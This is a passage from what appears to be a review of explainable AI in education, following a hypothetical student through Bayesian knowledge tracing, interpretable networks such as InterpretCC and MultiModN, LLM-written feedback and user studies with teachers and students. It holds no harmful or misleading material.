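|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

The two tables are the whole model, not an approximation of a more complex one. If Lena's tutor learns that she watched the videos on the train, he can give her the two points himself, which raises her estimate to 0.51, above the college's warning threshold of 0.50. He can also see what the card leaves out, such as her fortnight of illness.

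The scoring is somewhat crude, because a student who attempted five quizzes gets the same zero as one who attempted none. Additive models avoid this by learning a curve for each feature and adding up the heights of the curves. A well-known version is the explainable boosting machine from Microsoft Research. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes it as about as accurate as leading black-box models. A tutor could read from the quiz curve exactly how much Lena's count lowered her score. Such models are still rare in education, and *Automatic Piecewise Linear Regression for Predicting Student Learning Satisfaction* (2025) reports "a lack of effort" to apply them there.

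### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson published in 1994, is a readable model developed for education. Tutoring programs commonly use it to estimate students' mastery. *Knowledge Tracing* (2022) traces the idea to mastery learning, a theory of teaching in which students master the lower skills in a hierarchy before moving on to higher ones.

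The model treats a skill as something a student either has or lacks. She may have it and still answer wrongly (a slip), or lack it and answer correctly (a guess). For each skill the model needs four numbers, which developers usually estimate from past students' answers:

- the probability that she has the skill before she starts, here 0.40
- the probability of a slip, 0.10
- the probability of a guess, 0.20
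- the probability that she learns the skill from one exercise if she did not have it, 0.15

Imagine 100 students in this position. Forty have the skill, and 36 of them answer correctly. Sixty lack it, and 12 of those guess correctly. Of the 48 correct answers, then, 36 come from students with the skill, so a correct answer raises the estimate from 0.40 to 36/48 = 0.75. In general, if p is the current estimate, s the chance of a slip and g the chance of a guess, the estimate after a correct answer is

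p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g].

The other 52 students answer wrongly. Four of them slipped and 48 lack the skill, so a wrong answer lowers the estimate to 4/52, or 0.08. The formula is

ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − g)].

The model then raises the estimate by 15% of its distance from 1, to account for what the student may have learned from the exercise. After a correct answer, the estimate becomes 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.79, and after a wrong one it becomes 0.08 + 0.15 × 0.92 = 0.22. This new estimate is the starting point for the update after the next answer.

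| First two answers | Estimate after both |
|---|---|
| Right, right | 0.95 |
| Wrong, right | 0.62 |
| Right, wrong | 0.42 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0.18 |

A student can follow a good deal of this. The only evidence is her own answers on one skill, a right answer always counts in her favor, and the four numbers have everyday meanings. She would probably find the size of the changes harder to accept. With these settings, two right answers in a row reach the usual threshold of 0.95. One right and one wrong answer can leave her at 0.62 if the wrong answer came first, or 0.42 if the right one did. The order matters because the model includes learning but not forgetting. A student who improves may have just learned the skill, but when a right answer comes before a wrong one, it is more likely to have been a lucky guess.

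Teachers and students also can't see the model's assumptions on the screen. *Sparse Binary Representation Learning for Knowledge Tracing* (2025) lists two: a student who has mastered a skill never loses it, and mastering one skill has no effect on any other. Under the first assumption, a student's estimated mastery would be the same after a summer without practice. *A Survey of Explainable Knowledge Tracing* (2024) adds that the basic model ignores differences in what students know at the start and in how hard the questions are. A student who has just failed an unusually difficult question might well object that the calculation makes no allowance for its difficulty.

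### Open learner models

An open learner model is a system's estimate of what a student knows that the student or others, such as teachers and parents, can see. Researchers have built them since the 1990s. Most of the early ones used rules written by experts, so people could read them. Conati and colleagues give two purposes for opening the model: students may get better at judging their own knowledge, and they can point out mistakes in the estimate.

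The simplest form is a set of mastery bars. Yanjin Long and Vincent Aleven added these to a maths tutor, using Bayesian knowledge tracing to set their lengths. Students had to rate their own knowledge of each skill before they could see the bars. They then watched the bars grow or shrink to reflect the problem they had just finished. In a 2017 trial, students who used this version learned significantly more. Because they also rated themselves and shared in choosing the next problem, the result does not show that the bars alone would help.

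Other systems let students inspect the evidence. TARDIS used virtual recruiters to coach young people at risk of unemployment for job interviews. It recorded gaze, gestures and voice, estimated qualities such as the energy in the speaker's voice, and displayed the estimates with a timeline of the signals behind them. In a trial with 28 students aged 16 to 18, the half who saw this display improved significantly more on key interview behaviours than the other half. Human coaches also used the display in follow-up sessions, which may account for some of the benefit. An open learner model need not be interpretable. TARDIS, for example, used machine learning to make its estimates from low-level signals, and students could see the signals and the estimates but not the steps between them.

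A third kind lets the student dispute the estimate. In a system that Andrew Mabbott and Susan Bull tested in 2006, a student who disagreed could propose a different value. The system then listed its evidence, such as earlier answers that suggested a misconception. If she still disagreed, she could answer targeted questions to prove her point. Such a system needs a detailed record of what the student did and how each answer affected the estimate, so it is much harder to build on a neural network whose internal numbers people can't interpret.

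Mabbott and Bull also tried a version in which students could simply overwrite the estimate. It was the least popular version. Students, especially beginners, did not trust their own judgment enough and expected more support from the system. Conati and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal. They describe a later system that gave students as much freedom but also detailed guidance, and students who used it learned significantly more.

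### InterpretCC: a few features for each student

Bayesian knowledge tracing suits answers to exercises, but online courses also record clicks, pauses and sessions. Neural networks often predict well from such data. *InterpretCC* (Swamy, Montariol and colleagues, 2024) presents a neural network that uses only a small part of the record for each student and shows which part it used.

The model uses two networks. The first takes all the student's features, scores each one, and sets those below a threshold to zero. The second makes the prediction from the rest. Training penalises the use of many features, so the model uses few for simple cases and may use more for difficult ones. On data from online courses, the first network kept about 10% of 45 features, or four or five per student.

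A second version works with groups of features. People sort the features under headings such as effort, regularity and proactivity, and each group has its own small network, called an expert. The first network now gives each group a weight, often zero, and the prediction is the weighted sum of the experts' results. Suppose it gives Lena's quiz results a weight of 0.7, the timeliness of her video viewing 0.3 and everything else nothing. If the two experts estimate her chance of passing at 0.35 and 0.52, the prediction is

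0.7 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.52 = 0.40.

Her tutor could therefore see that the prediction came from quizzes and late videos, and that the quizzes counted for more. But each expert is still a black box, so he could not see how the quiz expert calculated 0.35.

The network that chooses the features is also a black box. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, Swamy's thesis, argues that this is acceptable because a tutor can act on which features counted but not on why the network selected them. That is reasonable, but the network reads every feature when it chooses, which weakens the thesis's claim that the model used no other aspect of the student's behaviour. If the network keeps Lena's quizzes only because her study was irregular, her irregular study has influenced the prediction without appearing in the explanation.

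### MultiModN: one source of evidence at a time

MultiModN, another network from the same thesis, lets a tutor see how a predicted probability changes as evidence comes in. It starts from a "state", a list of numbers that contains no information about the student. One small network combines the state with her quiz data to produce a new state, and another adds her video data. A further network can turn the state into a prediction after any step.

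With the outputs in Lena's earlier table, her estimate might start at 0.70, fall to 0.55 after her quizzes and end at 0.40 after the rest of her activity. If the model processed the quizzes last, the sequence would be 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40, and the quizzes would seem to account for a drop of 0.20 instead of 0.15. Shapley values average over such orders. MultiModN as tested uses a single fixed order, so the size of each step depends partly on the order the developer chose.

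MultiModN's main advantage is that it can skip a missing source of data. An ordinary network that takes all its inputs at once needs a value in every gap, and it can learn to predict from the gap itself. The researchers tested this on hospital records of patients with and without a diagnosis. In training they removed one source of data from only one of the two groups, and in the test they removed it from only the other. At the highest rate of removal, 80%, the ordinary network's AUC fell to 0.385, which is worse than guessing, while MultiModN's fell by about 10%. This could help a student whose video data are missing, but only if the college records them as missing, and Lena's log records instead that she did not watch.

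### Whether readable models are less accurate

Rudin calls the conflict between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data with meaningful features. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions more than any change of algorithm did.

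Other evidence points to a small loss, such as the gap of 14 pairs in every 1,000 between XGBoost and logistic regression on the Open University's records. An additive model misses effects that depend on a combination of features, such as late videos mattering more for a student who also skips quizzes. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, propose measuring this by adding up a black box's partial dependence curves, one for each feature, and comparing the total with its predictions. If the features are independent, the mismatch is the share of the black box's variation that no additive model could reproduce. Features in real data are often related, so the figure is usually only a rough guide. Whether a small loss matters depends on the use. A college with few places in a support programme might occasionally give one to the wrong student,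 and it would have to weigh that against what its tutors gain from seeing how the model reaches its predictions.

The results for InterpretCC are better. Swamy and colleagues predicted who would pass each of four online courses from the first 40% of the course. They scored the predictions by balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on passing students and its accuracy on failing students.

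| Course | Students | Black-box network | Neural additive model | InterpretCC, single features | InterpretCC, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signal processing | 4,012 | 82.8% | 85.2% | 90.8% | 84.9% |
| Geomatics | 452 | 73.0% | 65.1% | 71.9% | 81.6% |
| Household water treatment | 2,438 | 73.9% | 73.1% | 82.9% | 78.3% |
| African cities | 5,643 | 74.9% | 71.4% | 77.8% | 72.1% |

The neural additive model, which learns a curve for each feature with a separate small network, never did significantly better than the black box. InterpretCC with single features did so on two courses, possibly because ignoring most of the features removes noise. The table somewhat favours InterpretCC, though. Its last column takes the best of three ways of grouping the features for each course. The geomatics test group was only a tenth of the class, or about 45 students, and changing the training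 penalty moved the single-feature version from 71.9% to 81.1% on that course. On breast tumour data, the same version scored 78.2% against 89.7% for the black box, so using few features can lower the score considerably.

MultiModN roughly matched a network that took all its inputs at once. On a course with 5,611 students, MultiModN's balanced accuracy for predicting who would pass was 0.93, compared with 0.92 for the other network. For predicting who would drop out, it was 0.83, compared with 0.87. The dropout gap was within the margin of error.

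The main alternative to Bayesian knowledge tracing for estimating mastery is deep knowledge tracing, which uses a neural network to predict a student's next answer. Khalid, Deriyeva and Paaßen (2025) review studies comparing such models in *Does Interpretability of Knowledge Tracing Models Support Teacher Decision Making?* The standard neural model predicts the next answer more accurately than the standard Bayesian one, but extended versions of the Bayesian model match it. Simple additive models perform best on small datasets, and neural networks perform best on large ones. In one study, the Bayesian model was better at predicting scores on a test after the lesson, which arguably matter more to a teacher than the next answer.

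A college can settle the question for its own data by asking how accurate both the black box and an interpretable model are. Rudin proposes that anyone who introduces a black box for a serious decision should have to report how accurate an interpretable model would be. She thinks sellers have little reason to volunteer this, because it is hard to charge for each prediction from a three-rule list that anyone can copy. Interpretable models also take more work to build, because someone has to choose meaningful features and solve harder search problems, and many organisations have no analyst with that training.

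### A scorecard with 100 lines

Rudin cites the old finding that people can keep seven things in mind at once, give or take two. Lena's card has three lines. If it had 100, each line would still be clear, but nobody could see how the lines worked together or which ones mattered. The record behind the card would also be harder to check. If staff make a mistake in 1% of entries, more than half of all forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

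A large model can still provide a short explanation for one student. A balanced tree with 128 end points needs only seven tests to classify each student. InterpretCC similarly uses only four or five of 45 features for each student. Because these features differ between students, they give a short local explanation but not a global one. Swamy and colleagues concede that the explanations are no longer short when every feature matters equally.

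Cutting the number of features does not make them meaningful. The 45 in these courses include "RegPeriodicityDayHour" and "StudentShape", which few teachers could interpret without help. To address this, Swamy and her co-authors grouped the features under headings, taken either from educational research or from GPT-4, OpenAI's language model. The two groupings were about equally accurate on average. A heading such as "regularity" is easier to talk about than the measurements under it, but it doesn't show the tutor which measurement was low.

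### Whether teachers understand what they can see

Pinto and Paquette (2024) point out in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* that even a linear regression needs some explanation before most people can use it. Most students would learn nothing from seeing the formulas of Bayesian knowledge tracing next to their mastery bar, even though the formulas describe exactly how the model estimates mastery.

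Swamy and colleagues asked 56 teachers to judge the explanations from four interpretable models. The teachers imagined that they were assistants on the signal-processing course, and they saw predictions for four students, each with a short text and a chart. They rated every explanation from 1 to 5 on five qualities. The overall scores, weighted by how important the teachers considered each quality, were:

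| Model | Overall | Helps me give feedback | Enough detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterpretCC, single features | 3.78 | 3.77 | 3.67 |
| InterpretCC, groups | 3.41 | 3.37 | 3.10 |
| Self-explaining neural network, which learns its own concepts | 3.38 | 3.25 | 3.76 |
| Neural additive model | 3.20 | 3.08 | 3.18 |

The teachers preferred the version that listed a few specific features, and they rated it significantly higher than the two older models on everything except the amount of detail. The study did not include a black-box model explained with SHAP or LIME, so it cannot show that teachers prefer interpretable models to post-hoc explanations. The researchers also had to rewrite the older models' explanations heavily for a general audience, and the wording may have affected the ratings. Most importantly, the teachers reported how useful they found the explanations, but nobody checked whether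 they had understood them.

Pinto and Paquette designed a questionnaire to test an explanation of a neural network that detects when students "game" a maths tutor, for example by guessing quickly until an answer is accepted. The network compares a student's actions with a small set of patterns, which participants see as grids of coloured squares. Participants predict how the network will classify a new series of actions, then choose the one change that would reverse the classification. Correct answers are evidence that the explanation is both faithful to the network and understood, though Pinto and Paquette warn that someone could match the squares without knowing what the network is for.

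Understanding should also show in what teachers do. Khalid and colleagues had 12 university teachers choose exercises for simulated students and decide when each had learned enough. The lessons were about teaching camels to travel in space, so that the teachers' subject knowledge wouldn't affect their decisions. The teachers worked with three models in turn. Bayesian knowledge tracing and an additive model, which totals a set amount for each past success and failure, were readable. With both, the screen included a graph of the student's estimated ability. The third, deep knowledge tracing, produces no such estimate, so there was no graph.

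The readable models were far better when software made the decisions alone. Simulated students reached mastery after about 6 exercises with them and 14 with the neural network. Teachers also preferred the readable models, rating their usability at about 60 out of 100, against 50 for the neural network. But when teachers made the decisions, students needed 8 exercises under Bayesian knowledge tracing and 7 under each of the other two models. Teachers stopped too early in 16% of the Bayesian lessons and 3% of those with the neural network. One possible reason is that the Bayesian estimates tended to be too high, and teachers who saw them in the graph believed them. The sample was tiny, and the students were simulated.

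## Translating results into the language of the classroom

InterpretCC can show a tutor which four or five features it used for Lena. If one of them is "RegPeriodicityDayHour", the explanation is accurate, but he still won't know what to say to her. A third group of researchers would call that a failed explanation. They care more about what appears on the screen than about which model the college uses, and they want it to describe teaching and learning instead of the model's inputs.

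According to *XAI-Ed*, a workshop on explainable AI in education, researchers have concentrated on the technical side and neglected the pedagogical one, including what people learn from an explanation. A teacher has to decide what to do next and with whom. Getting from a list of feature scores to that decision takes several more steps, which data scientists fill in without noticing.

*LLMs for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (López-Pernas, Song and colleagues) gives the example of a model that predicts who will get a distinction. Its explanation gives an importance of 0.8 to starting assessments early and 0.6 to taking part in the forum. To use these numbers, a reader has to know what the model is for and what assumptions lie behind the scores. López-Pernas, Song and colleagues think it is often unrealistic to expect that of teachers and students. *iLLuMinaTE* (Swamy, Romano and colleagues,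 2024) cites an earlier study in which science and engineering professors struggled with such output and asked for "more concrete and granular insights" about individual students.

Some proposed translations are modest, such as a better title for a chart. Others replace the model's features with concepts from the subject being taught, or have a language model do all the writing.

Study advice alone does not answer all the questions teachers and students have about a system. In *Developing Artificial Intelligence Explanations for Technology Enhanced Learning*, Grawemeyer and Mavrikis worked with children with special educational needs and their teachers to design explanations for a maths program. The teachers wanted to know about the algorithm, the data it used and the ethics of using it, while the children were particularly curious about how the AI had learned maths.

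### Reading a chart

Most explanations reach teachers and students as charts, so they depend on graph-reading skill, which researchers call visualisation literacy. A short test called the mini-VLAT measures it with 12 multiple-choice questions. To allow for lucky guesses, the score is

R − W / (C − 1),

where R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones and C the number of options per question, here four. Someone with eight right and four wrong answers gets 8 − 4/3 = 6.67.

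A trial by Yan, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2024) tested how well 117 students in higher education read ordinary charts. Two of the three groups had the same median score, and the third had a median of 6. Of the participants, 59% rated their experience of data analysis as intermediate or better. If students like these get little more than half marks for reading ordinary charts, a college should not assume that its students can read a waterfall plot of Shapley values.

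Data storytelling is a way of designing a chart so that readers see its main finding without searching for it. Yan and colleagues kept each chart's type but removed clutter. They highlighted the key points with bold lines or contrasting colours, added notes, and wrote titles that explained what the chart showed.

Lena's waterfall plot might be titled "SHAP values, student 1187". In a data story, the title would be "Missed quizzes account for more than half of the gap between Lena and a typical student" (0.175 of 0.30). The bar for quizzes would be dark and the other two grey. The starting line would be labelled "typical student: 70%" so that nobody mistook it for the pass mark. A short note underneath could add that late videos account for most of the rest, and that the data do not show why she missed the quizzes.

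All of this makes the chart quicker to read, but it also means the designer has decided what the teacher will look at. Lena's teacher is less likely to ask about the videos when their bar is grey than she would be with a plain chart, and the videos are where the log is wrong.

Researchers disagree about who benefits most from data stories. *Chatting with a Learning Analytics Dashboard* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which the stories were particularly helpful to teachers with weak graph-reading skills. Yan and colleagues cite another study, in which data stories helped people at every skill level.

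The practical difficulty is the amount of work required. For the trial, one researcher drafted the data stories and several colleagues revised them, which is feasible for three charts but not for a college that updates hundreds of predictions every week. Jin and colleagues describe attempts to have teachers write rules about what a chart should highlight, but report that designers and researchers still had to turn the rules into graphics.

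### Statistics or chemistry

A data story changes how an explanation looks but leaves its content alone. Research with science teachers suggests that the content may matter more.

Feldman-Maggor, Nazaretsky and Alexandron, in *Explainable AI for Unsupervised Machine Learning*, worked with PETEL, an online platform for science teaching. One of its tools sorts students into groups with similar patterns of right and wrong answers, so teachers can plan different work for each group. For an activity on stoichiometry (calculating the amounts of substances in a chemical reaction), the tool formed four groups from the answers to 13 questions.

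The sorting algorithm does not show why it places a student in a particular group, so the researchers trained a random forest to predict each student's group from the student's answers. Its predictions were correct for about 92% of the students left out of its training data. The researchers then used SHAP to rank the questions by their influence on the predictions. This explanation is data-driven because it comes entirely from the statistics of students' answers.

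The ranking showed which questions mattered most for each group, but not whether students had answered them correctly. Questions 9, 6, 8 and 5 mattered most for two of the four groups. One of these groups had mostly answered them correctly, and the other had mostly got three of them wrong. A teacher who saw only the ranking would have had the same explanation for both groups. The dashboard showed right and wrong answers in a separate colour-coded table, so she would have had to combine the two displays herself.

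In interviews with twelve teachers, six accepted a ranking of the questions for the whole activity, and three were undecided about it. Five accepted the separate rankings for each group, and three more liked those rankings but not the charts. One of these three asked for a sentence instead, for example that most students in this group got the question right and most in the other groups did not. A data story would have provided something close to this.

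A domain-driven explanation describes the students in terms of the subject. For the stoichiometry activity, an invented example is "These students can balance an equation, but they compare masses in grams without converting them to moles." A chemistry teacher could plan a lesson from that sentence. It is also a much bolder claim than the ranking, because the data show only which questions the students got wrong, and somebody who knows chemistry has to infer the misunderstanding. An explanation based on a mistaken inference may be just as convincing.

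*The Impact of Explainable AI on Teachers' Trust and Acceptance of AI* (Feldman-Maggor, Cukurova and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches in a within-subject study of 41 practising chemistry teachers, each of whom judged every kind of explanation. The teachers found domain-driven explanations easier to understand than data-driven ones. Understanding, trust and acceptance of the software's recommendations were positively correlated, as the researchers had predicted from an existing theory of trust in automation.

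The comparison between the two kinds of explanation is fairly reliable for a small study, because the same teachers judged both. A teacher who likes educational software in general would tend to rate both kinds more highly, and the difference between them would remain. The correlations are weaker evidence, because the same teacher might also report more understanding, trust and acceptance without any of these causing another.

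The correlations also do not show that the teachers made better decisions. Understanding, trusting and accepting a recommendation helps a teacher only if it suits her students. To test whether the teachers decided well, researchers would have to include some bad recommendations and see whether the teachers who understood the explanations rejected the bad ones. The teachers' acceptance also depended on their views about teaching and on whether the tool might reduce their workload. A busy teacher could therefore accept a poor recommendation to save time, even if the explanation is good.

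### From scores to sentences

Someone also has to write the domain-driven explanations for every group in every activity. A large language model can produce them in seconds. In the simplest arrangement, a program sends the language model a prompt containing the feature scores, a description of the course and an instruction to explain the prediction to the student.

In an example from López-Pernas and colleagues, the scores 0.8 and 0.6 become a message telling the student that her "consistent forum participation and early completion of assessments" largely influenced the prediction, and that both correlate strongly with higher grades in the course. The message is far easier to read than the scores, but it also contains more information. An importance of 0.6 for forum participation means only that the model relied on it, not that this student took part consistently or that students who take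 part get better grades. The program has to put those facts into the prompt, or the language model may make them up.

López-Pernas and colleagues also describe a framework by Susnjak in which a language model turns SHAP scores and counterfactuals into a message. In one sample message, a full-time student with an average grade of 53% reads that she should engage more with online materials and quizzes. A counterfactual would normally specify how much more, so the message omits some of the detail. López-Pernas and colleagues note that the framework still needs a formal evaluation.

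Another approach leaves out the explainer. Pinargote and colleagues gave a language model the data from a dashboard and some background on the course, then asked it for a summary. Students appreciated the feedback on how much each member had contributed to group work, but disagreed about whether such detail was fair or necessary. Without feature scores, the language model has to select what is important in the data, and López-Pernas and colleagues warn that this may introduce bias or invented findings.

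Colleges also have to consider privacy, because a prompt about Lena contains her study records. The tutorial avoids sending these records to an outside company by running a small open model, about 1.5 gigabytes, on an ordinary computer.

### How iLLuMinaTE builds a message

iLLuMinaTE comes from the Lausanne group that built InterpretCC. It divides the work between two prompts, so that a language model first chooses what to mention and then writes the message. The design follows the psychologist's view, summarised by Miller in 2019, that people explain an event by finding its causes, selecting a few of them and presenting those to a particular listener.

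The system's neural network predicts whether a student will pass an online course, using 45 features from the first five weeks. One of three post-hoc methods then explains the prediction: LIME, the Contrastive Explanation Method or MC-LIME. The Contrastive Explanation Method looks for features that have to be present or absent for the prediction to stay the same. MC-LIME changes the features that LIME found to count against the student, first one at a time, then in pairs and so on, until the prediction flips. For Lena, changing only her quiz data could be enough to flip it.

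The next step is to choose among the causes. The prompt describes the model, the features, the explainer and the course, then gives the student's scores and her actual data. It also includes instructions for making the choice, of which Swamy and colleagues wrote eight sets. One just has the language model reason step by step, and the others follow theories of explanation from philosophy and psychology. The table gives five of these theories, with invented results for Lena.

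| Theory | What the language model should select | Possible choice for Lena |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Causes the student does not already know about | Her late videos, since she knows she skipped quizzes |
| Abnormal conditions | A cause that is unusual, recent and under her control | The quizzes she missed in the last two weeks |
| Necessity and robustness | Causes without which the result would have been different, and which apply widely | Quizzes or videos, but not regularity |
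| Contrast | What separates this result from the one that might have been expected | Her quiz count next to that of a student predicted to pass |
| Statistical relevance | How much each factor changes the probability | All three features, with numbers |

Lena would get noticeably different messages from the same prediction. The relevance version would probably help her most, since it mentions the videos and she could reply that she watched them on the train. But which version helps most depends on what she already knows, and the prompt doesn't include that, so the language model has to guess.

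The last prompt turns the selection, often a long report, into short feedback. It draws on Paul Grice's rules for conversation, which are to be truthful, relevant and clear and to give the right amount of information. The feedback must also answer three questions from John Hattie and Helen Timperley (2007): what the student is aiming for, how she is doing and what she should do next. Lena's feedback might read: "To pass, you need to be able to solve problems like those in the weekly quizzes. You have attempted fewer of them than most of the class, and this lowered your estimate more than anything else. Before you start the new material, try the quizzes for weeks 4 and 5."

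The researchers checked the selection reports with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the text used the model's prediction correctly. Three people marked 315 reports, and OpenAI's GPT-4o marked the whole set after its answers matched theirs about 95% of the time on a sample. Most scores were high, but the weakest were for using the content and structure of the course, which is arguably the point of translating. Between 95% and 97% of reports based on one of the contrastive prompts did this, compared with fewer than half of those based on statistical relevance. GPT-4o had also written some of the texts it marked, and the human markers agreed with one another less on the question about course content and structure than on the others.

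If LIME is wrong about which features mattered to the network, the message to Lena will repeat the mistake in friendlier words. A separate check is needed on whether the language model has reported LIME's scores correctly. Swamy describes iLLuMinaTE as "a communication layer" in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, which otherwise argues for moving away from post-hoc methods. The pipeline does not depend on LIME, and the layer could equally sit on top of an interpretable model.

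### What 114 students preferred

Swamy and colleagues then recruited 114 university students through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They asked the students to imagine taking three online courses and receiving explanations of their predicted success or failure in each. The students saw four explanations at a time, each with a short text and a chart. Three came from iLLuMinaTE and one from a post-hoc method without the language model. The students picked the one they preferred and rated all four.

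Students chose an iLLuMinaTE explanation 89.52% of the time, but choosing at random would have produced 75%, because three of the four options came from iLLuMinaTE. A fairer comparison is between single explanations. Students chose the ordinary one about 10% of the time and each iLLuMinaTE version about 30% of the time on average, a clear preference of roughly three to one. López-Pernas and colleagues report that 89.52% of students found the explanations more actionable and trustworthy, but the figure is a share of choices, not students, and concerns overall preference.

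The ratings follow the same pattern, with smaller differences. On a scale from 1 to 5, students gave the contrastive version 4.18 for usefulness and the ordinary explanations 3.59. The choice of explanation theory made no significant difference to the ratings, although the language model's instructions for each theory were quite different. Students may therefore have responded mainly to having readable feedback with a suggested next step, whichever theory was used to select the causes. GPT-4o made the charts for iLLuMinaTE, while the ordinary explanations had the standard LIME chart or one that the researchers had drawn, so the preference is not for the text alone.

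To test whether the explanations were actionable, the researchers asked each student to choose one of ten actions for the following week. The most popular were studying more regularly, with 200 choices, and attempting more problems, with 147. Only ten choices were for solving quizzes faster. They then raised the features that matched the chosen action in the data of students in the online courses and ran a neural network on the altered records. Predicted performance rose by 13.5% when the explanation was based on LIME, 14.2% with the Contrastive Explanation Method and 20.7% with MC-LIME.

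The gains in this simulation are changes in a model's predictions, since no student did any extra work. Such a model will usually predict a better result for anyone who studies more regularly or attempts more problems, whatever their reason for choosing those changes. The students' choices do show that they could use the text to make a sensible plan. It would take a trial in a real course to find out whether carrying out the plan would teach them more.

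### Twelve university teachers compare human and machine

*Evaluation of LLM-based Explanations for a Learning Analytics Dashboard* (Deriyeva and Paassen, 2025) compares explanations written by a language model with explanations written by teachers. This comparison helps test whether iLLuMinaTE's appeal comes simply from having readable text, in which case a teacher's explanation should do just as well. The dashboard in the study is an open learner model whose skill estimates come from an additive model that counts a student's past successes and failures. Twelve people with university teaching experience saw the dashboard with no added text, with text by human teachers, and with text by Qwen 32B, an open language model. The text explained the skill estimates and recommended how to continue with the course. Each version covered two simulated students.

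The table gives the differences in ratings as Cohen's d, the gap between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. By convention, a d of 0.8 or more counts as large.

| Comparison | Explanations of skill estimates | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Human text over no text | 0.82 | 2.40 |
| Language model over no text | 2.20 | 3.65 |
| Language model over human text | 1.34 | 0.95 |

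The huge figures for recommendations in the first two rows mean little, because the version without text contained no recommendation to be satisfied with. The more interesting result is in the last row, where these teachers preferred the language model's text to text that two of their fellow teachers had checked.

Deriyeva and Paassen acknowledge that the human texts had flaws, and that the language model's were longer and more detailed. The twelve participants read about two students per version, so they may have been reacting to the extra detail or to a few well-written sentences. In a second questionnaire, about the system as a whole, the teachers rated its performance better with the language model's text than with the human text, but they felt they understood what the system was supposed to do about equally well with either. The researchers did not ask any students, although they intend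 the explanations for students.

### A chatbot that answers and a chatbot that asks

The trial by Yan and colleagues is more informative because it tested understanding with questions that had right and wrong answers. The participants, who all had a background in healthcare, medicine or nursing, looked at charts of two student nurses caring for four manikins in a simulated ward. A bar chart showed how the nurses divided their time, a network diagram showed who talked to whom, and a map of the ward combined the nurses' positions, speech and peak heart rates.

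Participants went through three rounds, each with the same types of chart but new data. In each round they wrote 100 to 150 words on how the nurses had cared for the sickest patient while attending to the others, and then answered six multiple-choice questions. They had no help in the first and third rounds. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three kinds of help with the writing task.

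One group got data stories. Another got a chatbot based on GPT-4o that answered questions about the charts, using course documents and published papers that the researchers had supplied. The third group's chatbot also answered questions, but it led participants through the charts by asking them questions as well. It might ask what the thickness of the lines in the network meant, respond to the answer, and move on to the direction of the lines once the participant had understood. All three groups answered the multiple-choice questions without help, even in the second round.

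| Median score out of 6 | Data stories (36 people) | Answering chatbot (41) | Questioning chatbot (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, no support | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Second round, support while writing | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Third round, no support | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Every group improved, and the median time per correct answer fell from between 72 and 98 seconds to about 36 in each. We can't tell how much of this was due to the support, because no group went through the three rounds without any. Yan and colleagues argue that practice had little effect, because overall scores did not change significantly between the second and third rounds. But this doesn't rule out a practice effect, since most of the improvement came between the first and second rounds. In the second round, participants were seeing these charts and questions again, and some of them would surely have done better without help.

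Only differences between the groups can therefore show an effect of the support. The groups did not differ significantly in the first two rounds. In the third, the group that had used the questioning chatbot scored significantly higher than both other groups. Judging from the paper's test statistics, a randomly chosen member of that group would outscore a randomly chosen member of either other group about two times in three, counting ties as half a win. The answering chatbot did no better than the data stories.

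This is the best evidence so far that the form of an explanation affects what people understand, and that the benefit can outlast the explanation, at least for the length of a one-hour session. It also fits *A Computing Education Perspective on AI Explainability* (Issa and Romeike, 2026), which treats explaining an AI system as a form of teaching. Issa and Romeike have tried their framework on a tool for reflective writing, but only in a small exploratory case study.

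The trial does not show that the chatbot itself caused the effect. Educators and researchers wrote the guiding questions in advance, and nobody received the same questions on paper. A printed list next to the charts might have achieved much of the effect at almost no cost, though it could not have responded to wrong answers. The charts also described what two nurses had done, without making predictions. Reading them correctly is easier than understanding why a neural network gives Lena a 0.40 probability of passing, and the participants had no personal stake in the result. Another 24 people responded but did not finish the writing tasks, so the results may not hold for less persistent students.

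Graph-reading skill made no significant difference to scores in the second round, but in the third, each standard deviation of skill went with a score about 0.4 standard deviations higher. The support may have evened out differences between strong and weak graph readers while it lasted. There was no sign that any of the three kinds of support suited one skill level better than another.

Skill in using chatbots may matter more. Jin and colleagues compared a chatbot that answered questions with one that asked them, using similar charts and 81 participants. Both chatbots improved understanding. People who were better at using generative AI benefited most, particularly with the answering chatbot, and they tried more varied prompts. This study may not be independent of the larger trial, because the two papers share most of their authors and the trial's two chatbot groups also add up to 81 people.

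The explanation is still plausible. A chatbot that just answers questions helps only people who know what to ask. Lena has no reason to suspect that the college's log is wrong about her videos, so she would probably never ask about it. A chatbot that went through her features one by one and asked whether each looked right would give her the chance to object.

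## Letting teachers and students question and change the result

Suppose a chatbot asks Lena about each of her features, and she answers that she watched the videos on the train. Her estimate stays at 0.40 unless somebody can act on her answer. Because of this problem, a fourth group of researchers, and many lawyers, value an explanation mainly as a way to correct, overrule or contest a result. They expect an explanation to change little if people can't do any of these things. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who proposed counterfactual explanations, wanted them to help people understand a decision and give them grounds to contest it.

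Lena and her tutor could try to change several things, and the consequences differ.

| What changes | Who changes it | What happens to Lena's warning |
|---|---|---|
| The record | The college enters the downloaded videos as watched on time | The model gives her 0.53, above the threshold of 0.50, and the warning goes |
| The estimate | Lena or her tutor types in a higher number | The warning goes, but the number no longer reflects her data |
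| The decision | Her tutor dismisses the warning | It goes for now, but her estimate is still 0.40 and the next run may flag her again |
| The model | The college stops using on-time viewing as a feature | Her estimate changes, and so does everyone else's |

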